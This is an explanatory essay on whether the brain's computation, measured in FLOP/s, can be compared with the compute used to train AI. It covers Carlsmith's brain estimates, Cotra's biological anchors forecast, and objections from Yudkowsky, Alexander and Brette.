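# Whether the brain's computation can be compared with the computing used to train AI

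## What is being counted in a brain and in a training run

People have tried for decades to express the human brain's activity in computer units. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, lists a 1958 attempt by John von Neumann, in bits per second. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later used such figures to forecast when computer hardware would match the brain. Newer forecasts estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level artificial intelligence, starting from the computing performed by a brain, a human lifetime or the whole of animal evolution.

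The dispute is about whether floating-point operations can sensibly measure both the brain's computation and the computing used to train AI. Critics object that the two are different kinds of quantity, because brains and machines differ in how they learn, how they use energy and what they are made of. Others take the middle view that the comparison cannot establish how much computing training requires, but can give a loose upper or lower limit that probably holds.

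### Operations, rates and totals

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Here, FLOP refers to a total number of operations, and FLOP/s to the number per second. The V100, a computer chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 14 zeros). At full speed, it would perform about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day, and ten such chips would reach the same total in under two and a half hours.

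Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store numbers and move them to the right place in time. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication in his figures, so a computer with enough FLOP/s might still fall short in practice.

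Training a model and running it are separate computations. An artificial neural network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a procedure feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Running the trained model means passing a new input through the network without changing the parameters. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP on one image, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A V100 GPU at full speed would take about a ten-thousandth of a second to process the image and about 28 hours to do the training.

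For language models, engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting the work per parameter. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another 4. Take a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text. Its training compute is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running it skips the backward step and costs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so the training bill would pay for some 60 million answers of a thousand tokens each. (The rule presumes that every parameter works on every token. Some newer designs activate only part of the network at a time, and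 for them only the active parameters count.)

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It receives them mostly on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own down a single long fibre, the axon. The axon's ends meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage.

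Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight. Like the parameters of an artificial network, weights change with experience. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. A single spike produces thousands of these events because it reaches the synapses on all the axon's branches.

The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), Goriely points out that the study examined four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. A sample that small is consistent with an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study using the same technique, on five women aged 71 to 84, gave an average between 61 and 73 billion, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, whose group ran the later study, defended the usual figure in a reply, *Yes,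 the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), and stressed the difficulty of research on post-mortem human brains. The disagreement matters little here, because the whole range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two and the other numbers in the calculation are much less certain.

Synapses are harder to count because they are only a few hundred nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Carlsmith estimates an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Popular accounts often quote the low end of that range. Scientific American, for example, gives about 100 trillion, compared with 50 million connections in the brain of a fruit fly, which researchers have fully mapped.

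The brain's energy supply is too small for its neurons to average 100 spikes a second, roughly the rate that many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated the average rate that the energy supply allows in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Each spike lets ions leak across the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy from ATP molecules to pump them back. After general upkeep and maintaining resting voltages, the cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute left for this pumping. One spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ of them, and the cortex has some 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so the average neuron can fire about 0.16 times per second, or once every six seconds. When Lennie chose every uncertain value so as to understate the energy a spike uses, the rate rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

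Electrodes in living animals often record higher rates than this, for example 14 to 18 spikes a second in the visual system of macaques. This is probably because researchers find active neurons easily and miss the ones that hardly fire, which may be around 90 per cent of the total in some regions. AI Impacts, in *Neuron firing rates in humans*, estimates that this bias inflates measured averages about tenfold. It extends Lennie's energy argument to the whole brain, gets roughly 0.3 spikes a second, and settles on a range of 0.1 to 2. Rates also vary widely between neurons. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* lists some that fire 500 times a second or faster and others that fire less than once in ten seconds.

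Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying this by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second in one brain. The top of this range is a hundred times the bottom because the ranges for synapse count and firing rate each span a factor of ten. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted preferred rates closer to 10 spikes per second, which would raise the top of the range by another factor of ten.

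None of these figures is in FLOP yet. Converting them requires deciding how many operations to count per synaptic event, and brain compute estimates differ widely on that. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough.

### One brain, one lifetime, all of evolution

In discussions of "the brain's compute", people easily confuse three quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude. One is the rate at which a single adult brain computes, measured in FLOP/s. This rate can be compared with the speed of a computer or the computing power needed to run a trained model, but not with training compute, which is a total number of operations.

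Multiplying the brain's rate of computation by time gives its total over a lifetime. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, published a forecast in 2020 that counts from birth to age 32, or about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's lifetime anchor, a training estimate built on this total, is larger than the total itself. In a 2022 summary of the forecast, the research group Epoch AI reports the anchor as roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁸ after further adjustment.

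The total over evolution includes the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, even those of animals that left no descendants. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any one time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm, and estimated a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is seventeen orders of magnitude more than the plain lifetime product.

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right for one brain, Fugaku is 400 times as fast. It would need about a month to match the plain lifetime total, and about 8 × 10¹⁵ years to match the evolutionary one. The claim that computers have already passed the brain can therefore be true, nearly true or absurd, depending on which quantity is being compared.

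### Three questions inside "commensurable"

Choosing the quantity does not yet settle whether the comparison makes sense, because "commensurable" covers several questions that can have different answers.

Brains and machines do not appear to perform the same kind of operation. A FLOP is an arithmetic operation whose result the computer can reproduce every time, whereas a synaptic event is a chemical process that is partly random. At some synapses, a spike has less than a one in ten chance of releasing any neurotransmitter from a given release site. A modeller may represent the event as one addition, with the synaptic weight added to the receiving neuron's voltage, but this is a choice to leave out detail and doesn't mean that the synapse itself performs arithmetic.

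The question of sufficiency is how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to do what a brain does, by any method. Brain compute estimates address this question, which Carlsmith explains with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only existing bridge is steel. You can study how much load the steel bridge carries and calculate a number of bricks that would carry as much. That number would be enough, but not necessarily the minimum, since a better design might need fewer. It would make no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. A negative answer on likeness therefore leaves the question of sufficiency open. Carlsmith says that his estimates do not require the brain to perform anything analogous to a FLOP. They do require that a computer with the right software could perform the brain's tasks, which he assumes without defending.

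Forecasters need the brain's number to indicate how much computing it will take to produce such a machine. This doesn't follow from the number being sufficient to run one, as the rule of thumb for language models shows. If one copy of the earlier model with 1 billion parameters were trained on 20 billion tokens and another on 2 trillion, both would use 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token to run. But the first would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train and the second 1.2 × 10²², a hundred times more. Someone who measured only the computing used to run them, however exactly, could not tell which had taken more to train.

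Machines and people also differ in how much they practice. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Knowing how much computation each player does during one move would not reveal this difference.

The two questions are still connected. Training a model involves running it many times, so a model that needs more computation to run also needs more to train on the same data, which is why forecasters want to know the brain's rate of computation. But that rate is only one of the quantities multiplied together to estimate training compute. The neural network anchors, a set of estimates in Cotra's forecast, all start from the brain's rate but vary how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. According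 to Epoch AI's summary, they centre on about 10³² FLOP when that period is short and about 10³⁷ when it is long. This difference of five orders of magnitude comes from an assumption about learning, which can't be derived from counting synaptic events.

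## The case for estimating training compute from the brain

### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of camera images. The computer was far too slow to do even this in real time. His advisor, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec came to the opposite view, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He first compared the switching operations in a brain with those in a computer circuit, and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers at the time performed about 10⁶.

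In the mid-1980s Moravec found a better starting point in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Engineers know what the retina does and can write programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998) gives a later version of the arithmetic in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

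Moravec's original calculation scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons instead of by volume, and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. He changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s computing prices were falling faster, and he expected a $1,000 machine to reach his revised estimate of 10¹⁴ by about 2030.

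This method takes a task that both nervous tissue and a program can do and measures how much computing the program needs, so it doesn't require knowing how many operations a synapse performs. The doubtful step is the scaling, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Scaling by volume instead of by number of neurons changed the estimate tenfold. Moravec counted computer instructions rather than FLOP, but both of his totals fall within the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers plausible.

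### The cost of finding the program

Forecasters in this tradition, including Ray Kurzweil, expected human-level AI to arrive once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra recalls that "cheap" might mean $1,000 or $10,000, and that the forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She thinks that someone with a computer able to run the brain's program would still have to find that program, and that the forecasters did not ask "how difficult is it to find the program that constitutes the human brain?"

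Machine learning finds a model through training, so the missing quantity is training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. (TAI is short for transformative AI.) She means a single trained model that, if copied and deployed widely, would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictures a virtual worker that can do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thinks such a worker would be enough to produce that growth, though a less capable model might be enough too.

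Cotra looks to biology rather than extrapolating from AI's own history because nobody agrees on which measure of AI progress to plot. She has heard people argue that AI has automated only 0.1 per cent of jobs, which would put human-level systems a thousand years away. Others told her that vision, hearing, motor control and language were solved and only had to be combined, which would take a couple of years. Computing operations can at least be counted. Filan suggested that this might be false precision, since a clear unit doesn't help if progress in AI doesn't follow biology. Cotra replied that the biological comparisons are informative. They leave her uncertain between roughly 10 and 80 years, and she sees no good reason to widen that range to between one year and a thousand.

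### How close engineers come to nature

Cotra treats the brain as what Epoch AI calls a "proof of concept". Since brains exist, some amount of computation, organised in the right way, is enough for general intelligence. But engineers may organise it much less well than natural selection did, and we can't tell how much less well from the brain alone. To estimate this, Cotra looks at other problems that both nature and engineers have solved.

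An eye, for example, is smaller than a camera and has many more megapixels, if one translates sharpness of vision into pixels. The body also uses far less energy to build an eye than a factory uses to build a camera. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but are far more expensive to make. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, made a brief survey of such pairs. In Cotra's summary, human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. When Filan asked how unthinking nature could outdo engineers, Cotra replied that evolution had billions of years, whereas a small part of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century, and cameras are still improving.

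To apply this to AI, Cotra takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and assumes that machine learning in 2020 was a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than nature. She then subtracts one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. She estimates that such a model would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s when working at human speed, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

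Comparing AI models with animals provides a rough check on this. If machines need only modestly more computation than brains, a model of a given size should be about as capable as an animal with a somewhat smaller brain. The framework implies that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and slightly more capable than bees, and Cotra saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, cites a comparison with honeybees by Guille Costa of Open Philanthropy, who concluded that AI systems could probably do the most impressive things he could identify in bees. This is weak support, because there's no agreed scale for ranking a bee against a program that plays computer games or writes text. Still, if models that size had been hopeless at what insects do, that would have counted against Cotra's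 figure.

The survey of devices is also suggestive, but its result depends on what one measures, as the solar panels show. It also doesn't explain why the gap should be about the same for a lens as for a learning system. For example, a cheap chip already multiplies long numbers many orders of magnitude better than any human brain. The survey is most useful as a starting assumption. Engineers have usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature, so without better information one might expect the same of AI.

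### The six anchors

A model's size doesn't determine how much compute it takes to train, so Cotra considers six hypotheses about that amount. Each uses a biological anchor, a quantity taken from biology and converted into FLOP. The table lists the hypotheses from least to most compute, with the median training compute each predicts and the probability Cotra gives it.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
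|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's rate, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's rate and the size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's rate, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's rate, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
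| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and its medians for them, 10³² and 10³⁷, each differ from Cotra's by a factor of ten.)

The three neural network anchors assume the same hypothetical model, which runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. They differ in the "horizon", the time the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked at once, while a program learning a strategy game may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She gives the medium range the most weight because she thinks that models that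 learn from hours or days of work could do much more valuable things than models that learn from seconds, and that researchers can probably avoid waiting years for each result.

The genome anchor is based on the observation that evolution selected among genomes rather than individual brain connections. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, but a much larger brain grows from it. If researchers could search for something like a genome, they would have to find 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters instead of 3 × 10¹⁴. Cotra doubts that they could, partly because of a calculation about mice, whose genome is about as large as a human's. A model a tenth the size of a mouse brain would run on about 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If it needed one hour-long example for each byte of genome, training it would take 10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ FLOP, or 2.7 × 10²³, which Cotra estimates would cost $2.25 million. At that price,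 she argues, someone should already have built a model that could learn complex new skills, such as unfamiliar games, within minutes, but as of 2020 nobody had.

The evolution anchor is so large that Cotra finds it hard to see how an expert could be confident that it would not be enough. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP in training, which is less than she estimates the world's nervous systems perform in a second. She therefore gives a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough, and adds that 75 per cent would also be defensible.

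### From 10²⁴ to 10²⁸

The lifetime anchor is the most direct comparison between a brain and a training run. The hypothesis is that machines can learn about as efficiently as a child, so training should take about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra doesn't believe this would be enough, and raises the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

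Her first reason is that machines already need more experience than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Its program for the game Dota trained on about 200 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar on about 10,000, and none of these systems was close to transformative.

The size of the model also affects training compute in two ways. If the model has to be ten times as large as the brain, each training step takes ten times as much compute, and the model needs more examples. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the total training compute by roughly a hundred.

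The survey of devices supports the same conclusion. Cotra compares running a brain to the energy a device uses, and a lifetime of learning to the energy needed to manufacture it. Engineers fall further short of nature in manufacturing, where the gap is three to five orders of magnitude.

Finally, evolution may have given babies a rough innate grasp of faces, language and the way objects behave. A model would have to learn these things, or researchers would have to work out by trial and error how to build them in.

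None of this yields exactly three orders of magnitude, and Cotra says she chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily". Her distribution gives about an even chance that a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation would be enough, with a long tail of higher values.

Cotra then makes one more adjustment. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and she argues that if a transformative model had been that cheap, some company would already have trained one. She therefore rules out everything below 10²³ FLOP and reduces the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions at higher figures. This removes about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10²⁸.

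The brain accounts for a factor of 10²⁴ in the final estimate of 10²⁸. The remaining factor of 10,000 comes from what Cotra knew about machine learning, engineering and companies. She saw two ways the hypothesis might still be true. A model far smaller than the brain might be enough if it could learn from feedback every few seconds, or a large model might need far fewer examples than the trend implied. She thought both were unlikely, so she gave the anchor only 5 per cent.

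### One distribution from six guesses

Each anchor gives a range of possible values with a probability for each. Cotra multiplies each anchor's probabilities by its weight and adds the results. For example, if the lifetime anchor gave an 80 per cent chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough, it would contribute 4 percentage points to the combined probability (5 per cent of 80). The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The three anchors that require the least compute have 35 per cent of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65 per cent. The middle of the distribution therefore depends heavily on the medium-horizon anchor.

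Cotra describes choosing the weights as the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". When she gave all the anchors equal weight, the median year in which a transformative model would become affordable hardly changed. But the chance of this happening within five or ten years changed considerably, because equal weights gave the anchors with low compute estimates more weight than she had. The method is therefore much less useful for judging whether such a model is close than for forecasting the middle of the century.

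To get from FLOP to a date, Cotra projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would become cheaper and how much developers would spend. Her median estimate was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes that date as no longer plausible.

### What has to be true

The argument from the brain to a figure for training compute rests on five premises.

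1. A computer with the right program can do the brain's work. Moravec, Carlsmith and Cotra all take this for granted.

2. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is roughly right. Cotra considers this the most important number in her forecast, because every anchor depends on it directly or indirectly. If the true figure were 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹⁵, the lifetime anchor would rise a hundredfold. The neural network anchors would rise nearly ten-thousandfold, since a larger model also needs more examples.

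3. Engineers come about as close to nature in building learning systems as they have with cameras and solar panels. Without this premise, the brain shows that intelligence is possible but says little about what a machine would need.

4. Training can find the program. Cotra admits that the usual methods, which improve a model by many small adjustments, might get stuck however much computation they have. Karnofsky considers the related objection that trial and error will never produce human reasoning without a fundamentally new approach. He thinks this may be right, but points out that the forecast fails only if the missing ideas are beyond what researchers can find in the coming decades.

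5. Computing power is what holds AI back. Training also takes researchers, experiments, data and some way of letting the model attempt a task a huge number of times. Karnofsky warns that this last requirement may turn out to be prohibitively difficult for the tasks that matter most, such as scientific research, and in that case a developer could afford all the computation in Cotra's forecast and still have no way to use it.

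## The case that the two quantities are unlike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that forecasters should discard estimates of this kind and that wider error bars would not fix them. He makes the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which a character named after him argues with Moravec, Kurzweil and finally "OpenPhil", a stand-in for Cotra and her colleagues. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Yudkowsky invented most of his opponents' lines, so they reflect his understanding of the other side and may not match its actual views. Some neuroscientists and philosophers object separately that a brain may not perform any definite number of operations.

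### What the builders know

According to Yudkowsky, Moravec predicted in a 1988 book that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers passed that speed in 2008, but no such AI appeared. Cotra's explanation would be that Moravec left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks that adding it repeats the mistake with a different number.

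In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Available computing power rises over time and the requirement falls as people learn more, so he is confident that the two will meet, at which point human-level AI becomes possible. He denies that anyone can work out when. Moravec could plot available computing power on a graph, but nobody has a good way to measure knowledge, and the computing power required at each level of knowledge is almost entirely unknown.

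He argues that the brain doesn't help with R because it is a single data point, produced by natural selection, whose methods are unlike those of engineers. At most, it indicates how much computation natural selection ended up using.

A made-up example shows how much depends on R. Suppose that affordable computing grows tenfold every five years, that better methods cut the requirement tenfold every ten years, and that developers are now twelve orders of magnitude short. The gap shrinks by three orders of magnitude per decade and closes in 40 years. If a new idea now cut the requirement by a further factor of a million, the wait would fall to 20 years, and nobody could have predicted that by measuring the brain.

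The objection here is to inferring the computation needed to produce a mind from the computation needed to run one. Yudkowsky accepts that the brain's FLOP/s would be enough to run a mind. He is sure that a builder who knew enough could manage with fewer, partly because chips perform sequential steps much faster than neurons do. Carlsmith also allows that the missing knowledge could be an obstacle, writing in a summary for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough given the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

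### How far computing can stand in for knowledge

Cotra did allow for progress in knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that this treats new knowledge as only reducing the compute that one fixed method needs, whereas researchers who want results sooner and more cheaply will switch to other methods.

Yudkowsky tests the assumption by applying it to the past. It implies that methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, a team with 2006 techniques and fifty times as much computing power could have matched anything AI could do in 2021, which Yudkowsky does not believe. He also does not believe another implication of the assumption, that a team could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only twice the compute and no technique invented after 2017.

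Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) makes the objection with a story. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He uses the moon's size as his benchmark because the moon travels through space. He then extrapolates the growth of ocean liners from 1858 and arrives at 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. His forecast relies on size, but he needed to know about rockets. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers.

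But computing power differs from the length of a ship, because more of it can, in principle, make up for ignorance. A program with no knowledge of Go strategy could play perfectly by searching every possible game, if it had an absurd amount of computation. It matters how much computation is needed to replace a given amount of knowledge, and chess provides one of the few measurements.

Paul Christiano, Cotra's adviser, compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a much later engine. In an exchange that Alexander reproduces, Christiano estimates that the later algorithms would have let a team win in 1995 for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on compute, and that later hardware would have let it win for far less than a thousandth. Algorithms look much more important when the standard is what chess programs could do in 2015, because the old algorithms basically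 can't reach that level on any amount of hardware.

Both sides can use this result. Hardware is a good substitute for knowledge when existing methods can already do the task, but human-level AI would be something new. Mark Xu, another participant in the exchange, suggests that every algorithm has a range within which more computing improves it, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, adds that people usually find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. If he is right, K follows H, and a graph of computing power is a better guide than Yudkowsky allows. Charlie Steiner replies that advances in software could still change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and could be much less predictable than advances in hardware. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle this for systems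 close to human level.

More recent evidence is mixed too. In his later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky expected had occurred by February 2026, but that algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, where Cotra had assumed 1.3-fold. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, argues that such a change did occur when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question, which improved results without a matching increase in training compute. Alexander regards this change as too small to count. Either way, FLOP remained a usable measure of progress for those years, but Cotra's biggest error was underestimating how fast knowledge of algorithms would improve.

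### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky also argues against comparing resource use at all. If a brain's consumption were in general a valid basis for forecasting a machine's needs, he reasons, the method should work as well for energy as for computation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI should too, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. The room-sized computers of the 1940s already drew thousands of times as much. Because the method fails for energy, he concludes that it "proves too much" and is not valid in general.

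A defender might answer that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky says that they also use computation in very different ways, and that this seems less damaging only because people know less about it. People can see that the energy comparison is hopeless because they know that neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors. They don't know how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI will, and as he puts it, "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock." Anyone who expects the computation comparison to look worse once the details are known should already trust it less.

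That expectation may be wrong, because details can also reveal similarities. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and researchers have continued to borrow ideas from the brain. If the first human-level AI builds on this work, its use of computation may resemble the brain's more closely than its use of electricity does.

Even if one resource can't be compared, others might also be comparable. Birds and aeroplanes burn fuel so differently that nobody would estimate an airliner's fuel consumption from a pigeon's diet. But the same equation gives the lift from either one's wings, based on their area, shape and speed and the density of the air. The reductio therefore doesn't settle whether computation is more like diet or wing area.

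### Karnofsky's six conditions

Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied by listing six conditions under which he would take the brain's 20 watts seriously. He implied that computation, unlike energy, meets the equivalent conditions. If he is right, there is a principled reason to compare the brain with AI training by computation but not by energy.

He would want a measure of power that counted only what went into useful computation. Raw wattage includes the waste as well. An estimate of the brain's compute comes closer, since it covers what a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks and leaves out whatever else neurons do. But this condition is only partly empirical, because someone has to decide which of the brain's activities count as useful before anyone can measure them.

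AI's performance would also have to improve systematically as useful power increased. There is good evidence that computation meets this condition. According to Alexander's review, the scaling laws, which are the measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, mostly held up to 2026. Energy nearly meets the condition too, because a longer training run on the same chips uses more electricity. The chess results show, however, that performance keeps rising only while the method can use the extra computation.

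The condition is that the machines' consumption is only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Energy doesn't meet it, because computers passed the brain's 20 watts before AI was a field of research. For computation, the answer depends on the machine. The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2008, but individual AI models were still well below it when Karnofsky wrote. GPT-3 has roughly 10¹¹ parameters, so by the rule of thumb it uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be 500 times as fast. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates, the ratio could be from 5 to 50,000. The condition is empirical, but checking it requires an estimate of the brain's computation, and the critics dispute what such an estimate means.

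Karnofsky's next requirement is that AI should just be starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers could not reduce to exact rules. This is also an empirical matter, and it was true of the decade before he wrote. But it is true whichever resource we measure, so it gives no reason to compare computation rather than energy. It also doesn't show whether the successes came from computing power or knowledge, because researchers learned how to train networks with many layers from about 2006, while hardware was also getting faster. The successes therefore fit Yudkowsky's account as well as Cotra's.

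He would also expect AI to show insect-like abilities around when its consumption reached an insect's. This could be tested in principle, but the evidence is poor. Cotra's comparison of AI models with bees favours computation, though there is no agreed scale of ability. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky's character in his dialogue tells Moravec that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching spiders' vision and agility.

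A rough calculation for a fruit fly supports him. Its brain has 50 million connections, a two-millionth of the usual figure for a human, so scaling down Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second gives 5 million. The supercomputers of 1988 were hundreds of times faster, and nobody could make them see and steer like a fly. Cotra could answer that those machines could run such a program but not train it. Checking this would require knowing how much compute the training would have taken with the methods of 1988, which is Yudkowsky's unknown R.

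Finally, there would have to be no clearly better measure. Energy fails this test because extra power is useful mainly for doing more computation, so one may as well count the computation. Deciding whether computation passes means judging it against other measures, though evidence can inform that judgement. Alexander's review tracks progress in "effective" FLOP, which is the actual number of operations multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. This is arguably a better measure than plain FLOP, and the extra factor is an attempt to quantify knowledge.

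Energy and computation therefore differ in how waste is handled, in when machines reached the brain's level, and in whether a better measure is available. These differences are enough to answer the reductio, since a forecaster can reject 20 watts without rejecting 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but they don't answer the argument from knowledge, because all six conditions could hold while R stayed unknown. Karnofsky claims only that the comparison is useful as one tool among others, mainly for setting loose limits. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to approach the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using power. Yudkowsky, who regards the brain's software as very inefficient, expects scientists to surpass the brain's efficiency in using computation.

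### Counting operations in a physical system

Yudkowsky assumes that the brain performs some amount of computation. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, questions whether it does. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) starts from the textbook definition of an algorithm as a procedure that can be broken down into a finite set of elementary operations carried out in a certain order. Long division fits this definition, but the solar system does not, because the planets obey laws of motion without following a list of steps.

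Brette makes the same point in *What is computational neuroscience?* with a row of dominoes and a tent. Both respond to a push. One might describe the dominoes' response as an algorithm, with each fall as a step, but the tent bends and settles. Physics can describe exactly how the tent moves without dividing the movement into operations.

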